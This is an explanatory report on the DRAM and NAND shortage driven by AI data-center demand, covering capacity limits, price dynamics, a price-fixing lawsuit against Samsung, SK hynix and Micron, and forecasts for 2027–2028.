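More money would have added little supply in 2026 because the makers were short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house chipmaking equipment. TrendForce found that Samsung and SK hynix could expand slightly, but that Micron had to wait for its new factory in Idaho. According to Lee and colleagues, SK hynix would use most of its new space for HBM, so only Samsung had room to add much ordinary DRAM.

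A memory maker can increase output without new cleanrooms by switching to a newer process that fits more bits on each wafer. Samsung's latest process yields about 70% more bits per wafer than one two generations older, but output is low at first while engineers fix defects. These gains have also shrunk. According to Patel and colleagues, DRAM density has only about doubled in the past decade, compared with a hundredfold gain per decade when progress was fastest.

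The makers attribute the shortage to both these limits and AI demand. On Micron's March call, Mehrotra listed scarce cleanrooms, long construction times, the growth of HBM and its heavy use of wafers, and shrinking gains from new processes. For NAND, he added that some makers were giving cleanroom space to DRAM, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q2 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

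Two observations support the claim that factories were full. Micron held less than 120 days of DRAM stock in March, which it called especially tight. TrendForce reported that by July the makers were getting more output from existing factories by speeding up process changes and switching less often between products. Companies that wanted to hold back output wouldn't need to take those steps.

Investment did rise once the boom was obvious. Micron spent $27.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and plans to spend about $25 billion in the following six months. Most of the increase over its earlier plans is for construction, largely of cleanrooms due in late 2028 or later, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*.

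### Why a small gap can multiply the price

Suppose memory makers produce 100 units and can't produce more. At the old price, data centers want 60 units and everyone else wants 50. The price has to rise until buyers want only 100. How far it rises depends on how much they cut their purchases each time it doubles:

| Buyers' reaction when the price doubles | Output | New price |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone buys 20% less | 100 | 1.3 times the old price |
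| Data centers buy the same, others 20% less | 100 | 2 times |
| Data centers buy the same, others 10% less | 100 | 4.3 times |
| Data centers buy the same, others 20% less | 105 | 1.4 times |

If data centers don't react to higher prices, the other buyers, who account for half of demand, have to give up all 10 missing units. They get 20% less memory than they wanted, even though the shortage across the whole market is only 10%. The last row shows that 5% more memory would prevent more than half of the price increase.

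The real gap was probably close to the 10% in this example. Goldman's demand forecast already assumes that high prices reduce purchases of memory for phones and PCs. If demand for everything except servers and HBM had kept growing at 18%, total demand would have been about 130 instead of 125, which is 9% more than the supply of 119.

Buyers did react weakly. Goldman sharply raised its price forecast in February but cut its forecasts of 2026 DRAM demand by only 7% for phones and 3% for PCs. TrendForce found that memory for some cheap consumer products came to cost more than the products sold for, yet purchases slowed only slightly (EMSNow, *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*).

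Supply barely reacted either, as Goldman raised its forecast of 2026 DRAM supply growth only from 20% to 21% in the same update. With supply almost fixed, a tripling of the price is plausible if buyers outside data centers cut their purchases by 10% to 20% each time the price doubles.

### Stockpiling, duplicate orders and old servers

Stockpiling can matter a lot when the gap between supply and demand is small. If server buyers add two weeks' worth of DRAM to their stocks over a year, they buy about 4% more than they use. Server DRAM is 44% of all DRAM demand, so this adds 1.7% to world demand, about as much as the shortfall TrendForce estimates.

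There is good evidence that buyers stockpiled memory, though not all the time. Cloud companies built up DDR5 stocks in the third quarter of 2025, and server buyers were stockpiling again a year later. Lee and colleagues expected PC and server makers' DRAM stocks to fall in early 2026, and phone makers' stocks were already very low. But TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) found that buyers were stockpiling solid-state drives in the same months. StorageNewsletter reported that makers of consumer products were also willing to pay extra for priority in case the shortage got worse.

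A buyer who places duplicate orders never intends to accept all the chips. A company that needs 100 units might order 100 from each of three makers and cancel two orders once the first arrives. Until it cancels, the makers together see demand for 300 units. Patel and colleagues describe widespread double and triple ordering during the pandemic, when suppliers struggled to tell real demand from panic.

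Nobody has published a count of duplicate orders for 2025 or 2026. TrendForce reported in February that suppliers had to judge customers' actual demand before allocating chips, so they evidently didn't assume every order reflected real need. Long-term agreements with large deposits make false orders expensive. Duplicate orders may have strengthened the makers' position in price talks, but they can't explain growth in the bits that customers received.

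Companies also had ordinary servers to replace. Even if ordinary servers used all the server DRAM in 2025, the mid-teens growth in shipments that Micron expected would account for only 6 units of the 25-unit total increase in Goldman's table. Replacement alone accounts for less, because some of the new servers run software for AI agents.

A shortage of hard drives in late 2025 also contributed. It led cloud companies to order SSDs instead, according to TrendForce. That increased demand for NAND even where the amount of data to store hadn't changed.

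### Testing the two accounts

One way to test a cause is to ask whether the shortage would have happened without it. At the old prices, the gap in 2026 would have been about 11 units on Goldman's scale. Several changes could have reduced it:

| Change | Effect on the 11-unit gap |
|---|---|
| Demand for server DRAM and HBM grows by 20% instead of 44% | Closes it |
| The three big makers have 9% more wafer capacity | Closes it |
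| The number of ordinary servers doesn't grow | Reduces it by at most 6 |
| Server buyers don't add two weeks of stock | Reduces it by about 2 |

Both AI demand and missing capacity pass this test, so it can't settle which is to blame. It is more helpful to look at what the companies could have known at the time. To have 9% more capacity in 2026, or about 130,000 more wafers a month, the memory makers would have had to commit to new factories years earlier, probably while they were losing money and shutting down equipment. The cloud companies, by contrast, chose to increase their spending by almost 80% in one year, knowing that memory was already scarce.

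Demand is therefore the better explanation for the shortage of server DRAM, though the downturn explains why the industry had so little room to respond.

The NAND shortage is harder to blame on demand alone. Goldman expected demand for enterprise SSDs to grow by 58% in 2026, while phones and PCs wouldn't need any more NAND than in 2025. But it estimated that the largest makers' NAND capacity had fallen by 15% during 2025, from 1.39 million wafers a month to 1.18 million. That drop was much larger than the 4.2% shortfall Goldman forecast. Samsung and SK hynix were limiting NAND investment in favor of DRAM and HBM, and by early 2026 makers were converting some NAND lines to DRAM because DRAM earned more.

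A separate part of the shortage arose because the large memory makers were retiring older DRAM. In a report outline from GII Research, TrendForce predicted that consumer DRAM prices would rise despite weak demand, because so little DDR3 and DDR4 was available. By the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce considered the large makers' withdrawal the main cause of the imbalance between supply and demand in that market. Data centers contributed only indirectly, by giving the makers a more profitable use for the same factories.

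Graphics memory shows the indirect effect. Demand for it weakened in early 2026 after Nvidia lowered its sales targets for new graphics cards, but its price still rose because it is made on production lines similar to those for DDR5.

### Did the makers collude?

Memory makers profit from scarcity. In the made-up market, if data centers buy the same amount at any price and other buyers take 20% less when the price doubles, 100 units sell for twice the old price each, but 105 units sell for only 1.4 times the old price each. Producing 5% more therefore cuts the industry's revenue by 27%.

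The same is true of a single large company. A maker with a third of the market would lose about 20% of its revenue by adding all five units itself. A small maker that started with five units and doubled its output would earn 39% more. Large makers can therefore have a reason to limit output even if they never talk to each other, though not if buyers are more sensitive to price than assumed here.

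Seventeen American consumers and small businesses sued the three big memory makers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, on June 25, 2026, alleging that they conspired to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM. The plaintiffs argue that rapidly rising prices would attract more supply in a competitive market, because at least one company would expand to win customers, according to VGC's *Judge throws out RAM makers’ attempt to dismiss lawsuit*.

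The makers asked the court to dismiss the suit as a "repackaged version" of one they had already beaten (Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*). In 2022 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of similar claims about 2016–2018. The makers also argued that booming AI demand was an obvious innocent explanation.

On November 14, Judge Noël Wise, of the federal court for Northern California, let the case proceed. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks only whether they make an agreement plausible. Similar behavior isn't enough, because competitors may lawfully copy each other. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) describes how she treated the main allegations:

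| Allegation | The judge's view |
|---|---|
| All three moved capacity to HBM | Not enough alone, since HBM was more profitable at the time |
| All three decided to drop DDR4 within one quarter of 2025 | Supports the claim |
| They locked in HBM contracts and failed to expand ordinary DRAM despite record prices | Supports the claim |
| From January 2026, all three asked customers nearly identical vetting questions | Strongly supports the claim |
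| Their executives met at industry conferences | She didn't rely on it |

She rejected the idea that the companies were merely watching each other like hawks and compared them to "hawks flying in formation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*.

The vetting questions came after DRAM had run short, so they can't have started the shortage. They may also have been innocent, since suppliers had reason to check for stockpiling and duplicate orders. But that wouldn't explain why three competitors used almost the same wording, and evidence of how that happened would be more useful than anything in the price data.

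The HBM contracts are weaker evidence because talks for 2026 began when buyers still set DRAM prices. A maker that committed wafers to HBM then couldn't know that ordinary DRAM would soon earn more. The DDR4 decision is harder for the makers to defend. They told the court that they feared Chinese competition, which would be a good reason for each to leave the DDR4 market, but the judge noted that this wasn't in the complaint and gave it no weight.

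The behavior of companies outside the lawsuit is only partial evidence of whether the memory makers conspired. Live Trading News' *The China Chip Shock* (2026) reports that the Chinese maker CXMT increased its revenue by 874% in the first half of 2026. That is probably far more than higher prices alone could produce. The growth fits the complaint's argument that high prices should attract supply, but a small maker could also gain from expanding without any conspiracy among its rivals. CXMT also has state backing, so its growth isn't purely a response to price.

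Samsung and SK hynix have since begun expanding output of older memory at their factories in China, according to a summary in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi opens lower as Nvidia earnings loom*. The plaintiffs say this kind of response to high prices was missing, but the expansion came about a year after the shortage began.

Memory makers have fixed prices before. In an American case from the early 2000s, Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix, pleaded guilty and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. Micron avoided prosecution through a leniency program (SlashGear's *Two Companies Make Most Of The Memory Chips Inside Of Our Devices* (2026)). The case shows that memory makers can form a cartel, but it isn't evidence that they did so in 2025.

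No competition authority appears to have ruled on the current shortage. The three companies had until December 7, 2026, to answer the complaint, and the judge scheduled the first case management conference for January 12, 2027.

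## When could the shortage end?

DRAM prices will probably stop rising during 2027, but supply is unlikely to catch up with demand before 2028. NAND flash should get cheaper sooner. Memory makers expect the shortage to last longer than most analysts do. The makers have already scheduled most of the new factories, so the biggest uncertainty is how long data center operators will keep buying at the current pace.

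### How new supply arrives

Building a memory factory and bringing it to full production often takes three to five years, according to Deloitte. CSIS puts the cost at $15–20 billion. The maker constructs the building and its cleanrooms, installs the equipment, and then reduces defects until most of the chips work. Micron warned in 聯合新聞網's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺 客戶長約卡位、銅鑼廠明年出貨* that a factory usually needs several quarters after its first wafers before it adds much supply.

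Factories that open in 2027 will therefore do little to ease the shortage that year. In July, TrendForce expected them to increase production meaningfully only in the second half of 2027 and to contribute substantial output in 2028.

Moving an existing production line to a finer process is quicker than building a new factory because it needs only new equipment. It also lets the supply of bits grow much faster than the number of wafers. SEMI (2026) forecasts that global DRAM and NAND capacity will rise about 2%, from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027. Micron expects its own bit supply to grow by a percentage in the low 20s.

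This made-up factory starts with 100 wafers that each hold one unit of data. The new process fits 70% more bits on a wafer, as Samsung's latest process does compared with the one two generations older.

| Step | Wafers | Units of data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Add two wafers | 102 | 102 |
| Move 30 wafers to the new process | 102 | 123 |
| Switch eight of the old-process wafers to HBM, which holds a third as much | 102 | 118 |

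Output rises by 18% with only 2% more wafers, and it would have risen by 23% without the switch to HBM.

Much of the industry's investment goes into such conversions. SEMI expects spending on memory factory equipment to grow 29% to $52 billion in 2026 and another 11% to $57 billion in 2027. Deloitte forecasts that total capital spending by the three largest memory makers, including buildings, will be nearly 4.4 times as high in 2027 as in 2024.

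### The main new factories

| Maker | Site | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Yongin, South Korea | Building complete in February 2027 |
| Micron | Idaho, first factory | Mid-2027 |
| Micron | Tongluo, Taiwan | Mid-2027 |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, South Korea, fourth factory | Mass production in 2027 or later |
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, fifth factory | 2028 or later |
| Micron | Japan | Mid-2028 |
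| Micron | Idaho, second factory | Mid-2028 |
| Micron | Singapore (NAND) | Second half of 2028 |
| SK hynix | Indiana, United States (HBM) | Late 2028 |
| Micron | New York | Full production in 2030 |

*Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand By End 2027* (Chee, 2026) gives the dates for Yongin and Pyeongtaek. MarketBeat gives Micron's newest dates for Idaho, Taiwan and Japan, PhoneArena's *The RAMpocalypse won't end until late 2027* covers the Singapore factory, and PC Gamer's *The three big players in computer memory are all building new factories* covers Indiana and New York. Micron is also opening an HBM packaging plant in Singapore in early 2027, but it won't increase wafer production.

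Companies have brought some of these dates forward. In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from Idaho in the second half of 2027 and extra capacity from its second factory there only after 2028. SK hynix is about three months ahead of its original plan at Yongin.

Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* forecasts that DRAM capacity will grow 50% between 2026 and 2028, with the expansion arriving more than six months earlier than the firm had previously expected. If that figure measures bits, it is about what Micron's forecast implies, since two years of 22% growth compound to 49%. If it measures wafers, as capacity figures usually do, bits would grow much faster, and a glut would be more likely.

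### TrendForce's two scenarios

On November 27, TrendForce published two scenarios for conventional DRAM contract prices. It said buying had slowed slightly since early in the fourth quarter, as companies reconsidered their plans for 2027 and 2028. The assumptions in the table come from 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*.

| | Base case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Server shipments | Growth slows in 2028 | Growth slows in 2027 |
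| Stocks of memory | No general reduction | Server makers cut orders, and the whole supply chain runs down its stocks |
| Smaller AI cloud firms | May buy less if Nvidia lends less | Reduce investment, and some merge |
| American export rules | Those already announced | Stricter and broader rules |
| Prices in 2027 | Rise by less each quarter, then level off in the second half | Start falling in the fourth quarter |
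| Prices in 2028 | Fall from the first quarter | Fall faster |

The second case is pessimistic only for memory makers. In both cases, the supply of bits keeps growing strongly through 2028. The turning points are one quarter apart, so the main difference is how far prices fall afterward, which TrendForce hasn't quantified. TrendForce also has no scenario in which prices keep rising through 2028.

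TrendForce had given quarterly figures at an event in Seoul nine days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* reported similar forecasts from the brokerage GF Securities.

| DRAM price increase in 2027 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, November 18 | 5–10% | 3–8% | 0–5% | 0–5% | 8–31% |
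| GF Securities, earlier | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3% | 27% |
| GF Securities, revised | 6% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Compounding the quarterly increases gives the last column. Counterpoint also expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027.

Prices could stabilize and still be very high. GF Securities expects the contract price to peak at $16 per gigabyte in 2027. In its main scenario, the price then halves to $8 in 2028. In its other two scenarios, the price falls by 25% to $12 or by 75% to $4. Counterpoint's figures imply that DRAM cost an average of roughly $3.40–4 per gigabyte in the third quarter of 2025. Only the 75% fall would bring prices back to about that level, and the main scenario would leave them at least twice as high.

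### Why NAND could turn first

TrendForce expects an oversupply of NAND and falling contract prices in 2027. Chinese cloud companies can't get enough AI processors, so they have cut their planned purchases of enterprise SSDs. These cuts are larger than the growth in North American orders, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂*. PC and phone brands are also likely to put less storage in each device, while some NAND makers are still expanding.

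On November 25, TrendForce lowered its forecasts of 2027 revenue to $419.3 billion for NAND, still up 29% from 2026, and $1.15 trillion for DRAM, still up 69%. NAND revenue can grow while prices fall because prices rose so much during 2026. For example, if a drive's price climbed steadily from $100 to $200 during 2026, its average for the year would be $150. If the price then fell to an average of $180 in 2027, a maker that sold the same number of drives would take in 20% more.

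### Why the memory makers expect a longer shortage

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | March | 2028 is the likely turning point | Sells market research |
| SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won | March | Shortage lasts until 2030 | SK Group is the parent of SK hynix |
| IDC | June | Imbalance lasts beyond 2027 for key products | Sells market research |
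| Samsung | July | Shortage worsens in 2027 and lasts through 2028 | Sells memory |
| TrendForce | November | DRAM prices fall from early 2028, or late 2027 | Sells market research and price data |
| Micron | December | 2027 and 2028 are tighter than 2026 | Sells memory |

IDC (2026) adds that the conditions behind high prices won't last indefinitely. Counterpoint's view comes from *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026), and Chey's comes from *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* (Maruccia). Samsung gave its forecast on its July earnings call, which Chen (2026) covered in *Samsung*.

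In late October, Samsung and SK hynix both expected shortages to continue for years despite rising investment (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors in September that the company had no "line of sight" to a balanced market (Tom's Hardware, *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*).

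Digitec's *Trendforce* points out that the two sides are partly measuring different things. TrendForce forecasts the price of conventional DRAM, while the makers are describing the whole market, including HBM. Memory could therefore stay scarce in 2027 even as prices level off because buyers can't afford higher ones. But falling prices from the start of 2028 are hard to reconcile with Micron's claim that 2028 will be tighter than 2026.

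Digitec also suggests that the makers spoke before the recent signs of weaker demand appeared. That no longer explains Micron's position, because on December 1, when asked about worsening sentiment toward AI, Mehrotra said demand was strong and supply was tight.

Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because they are then more willing to sign multi-year contracts and pay high prices. Jason Chen, chief executive of the PC maker Acer, has accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. Acer buys memory, so it benefits when customers expect the shortage to end soon.

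Micron is investing its own money based on its forecast, but if demand weakens, it can leave some cleanrooms empty and avoid much of the cost. Construction will account for almost half of its capital spending in fiscal 2027, up from a third in 2026, and the company intends to equip the new space as customers need it.

TrendForce doesn't sell memory, but its forecasting record is mixed. In late 2024 it dropped a forecast that DRAM prices would rise in 2025 and predicted a decline instead, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices fall in 2025 amid weak demand and rising inventory*. By the end of 2025 there was a shortage. Within a month, TrendForce raised its forecast for price increases in the fourth quarter of that year from 18–23% to the 45–50% reported in SemiMedia's *Q4 DRAM pricing outlook* (2025). A forecast that prices will start to fall in a particular quarter more than a year away deserves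 little confidence.

There is more agreement about the general pattern. On November 24, Goldman Sachs cut its target prices for Samsung and SK hynix shares. It said 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, but was cautious about 2028. This summary comes from a headline accompanying 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).

Chee, citing Nikkei Asia, wrote that makers expected to meet only about 60% of memory demand by the end of 2027. Maruccia, citing the same report, applied this widely repeated figure to HBM alone. Maruccia's version is more plausible, because TrendForce put the gap for all DRAM at only 1–2% in 2026, although it expected the gap to widen in 2027.

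### What could reduce demand?

**Smaller hyperscaler budgets.** In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months (CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*), up from 30% in October (Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*). Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020.

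Fund managers can sell a company's shares, but they don't set its budget. The hyperscalers that have discussed 2027 expect to spend more, and their customers also seemed committed to AI spending in the summer. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies from May through July, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

An announced cut might also be too small to affect the shortage. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October, apparently because deliveries were late, and a similar announcement would be enough to prove the 52% right.

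The four hyperscalers account for about a quarter of world spending on memory. If they made a large cut and bought a fifth less than planned, total demand would fall by about 5%, as much as the DRAM shortfall that Goldman forecast for 2026. Buyers who had not been able to get enough memory would take some of those chips, but probably at lower prices.

**Nvidia could lend less to smaller cloud firms.** Nvidia helps finance some neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI processors, which lets them buy more servers and the memory inside them. S&P Global Ratings has warned that it could downgrade Nvidia's credit rating and that Nvidia might then reduce this funding, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia makes 44% of its data center sales to customers other than hyperscalers, but only some of these customers are neoclouds, and not all of those neoclouds depend on Nvidia's funding.

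**Export rules.** The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, has restricted data centers' access to advanced AI chips if they supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Chip factories also need its permission to make advanced processors for Chinese designers. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, where buyers now need an export license.

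These rules reduce demand for memory in Asia, but they may not reduce world demand, because Nvidia's other customers could buy the processors instead.

A shortage of electricity can delay a cloud company's memory orders even when the company has the money. TrendForce thinks power limits could affect data center construction in 2028. It also reports that the industry expects US policy toward data centers to become more restrictive after the November midterm elections.

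Some Chinese cloud companies have reduced the amount of server DRAM they plan to buy outside long-term agreements in 2027. North American companies took most of the chips this freed up, so total DRAM demand is still growing strongly. The North American companies didn't fill the gap in SSD orders, which suggests they want DRAM much more urgently than storage.

Designs that use less memory could also help, and TrendForce reported in August that several cloud companies besides Nvidia were considering them.

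### How a building boom could end in a glut

Memory makers decide to build factories when prices are high, but the chips arrive years later. Each company plans its expansion without knowing exactly how much its rivals will add. They can end up with too much capacity while demand is still growing, if it grows more slowly than they expected.

Suppose supply in 2026 is 100 units and buyers want 105. Supply then grows by 22% a year, in line with Micron's forecast.

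| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 100 | 122 | 149 |
| Demand, growing 25% a year | 105 | 131 | 164 |
| Demand, if growth slows to 10% in 2028 | 105 | 131 | 144 |

If demand keeps growing 25% a year, the shortage gets worse, as Micron and Samsung predict. If growth slows to 10% in 2028, supply exceeds demand by five units, even though buyers want more memory than ever. In this example, the market balances if demand grows about 13% that year.

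Buyers' inventories would make the change more abrupt. A company that uses 100 units a year and adds two weeks of inventory buys about 104. If it uses up that inventory the following year, it buys only 96, so its orders fall by 8% even though its memory use is unchanged. Counterpoint sees a risk that server buyers will place duplicate orders, which would disappear even faster.

Mina Kim, an economist quoted by PC Gamer, expects DRAM prices to follow the usual pattern and fall more slowly than they rose. But Digitec notes that they collapsed within a few months in 2022.

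Memory makers have little incentive to stop production early in a downturn. Micron's gross margin is about 86%, so its prices could fall by 80% and still cover its production costs.

The makers also have plenty of money for expansion. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that DRAM will bring Samsung, SK hynix and Micron about $300 billion of free cash flow in 2026. At CSIS's cost per factory, that would pay for 15 to 20 factories. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors were already asking in July whether the boom would lead to oversupply. Chinese makers are expanding too, and Counterpoint now ranks YMTC third in the world by NAND volume.

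Long-term agreements may soften a downturn, because customers have to pay for the agreed volumes. Chen reports that Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts. But these contracts could make prices less stable for everyone else. If 65% of purchases are fixed and total demand drops by 10%, purchases outside the contracts have to fall by 29% (10 ÷ 35). Buyers without agreements, who faced the steepest price increases in 2026, could then get the biggest discounts.

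### Which signs would come first?

- **Spot prices.** These usually fall below contract prices in a glut. They also gave an early signal of the shortage. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, DRAM spot prices began to soar in May 2025, while increases in the average selling price, which includes HBM, were still getting smaller. Few chips trade at spot prices, though, so a brief dip could be misleading.
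- **Orders outside long-term agreements.** Buyers can drop these without paying for chips they don't take. The Chinese cuts are the first clear example. The more important test is whether North American cloud companies keep taking the leftover DRAM.
- **Stocks.** TechInsights counted 31 weeks of memory inventory in early 2023, during the last glut. Micron had less than 17 weeks of DRAM in March 2026. Rising stocks at the makers would be hard to explain if customers were still short, but stocks at cloud companies could grow for months before the makers noticed.
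- **Hyperscalers' budgets for 2027.** The companies usually give their annual forecasts with the results they publish in late January and early February. Memory prices affect these totals, so forecasts of server shipments and power capacity will be more useful.
- **Equipment orders.** If makers finish new cleanrooms but delay the machines for them, they probably expect weaker demand. This would come too late to prevent an oversupply that had already begun, but it would limit how long it lasted.

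By early December 2026, the signs for NAND had worsened more than those for DRAM, whose contract prices were still rising.
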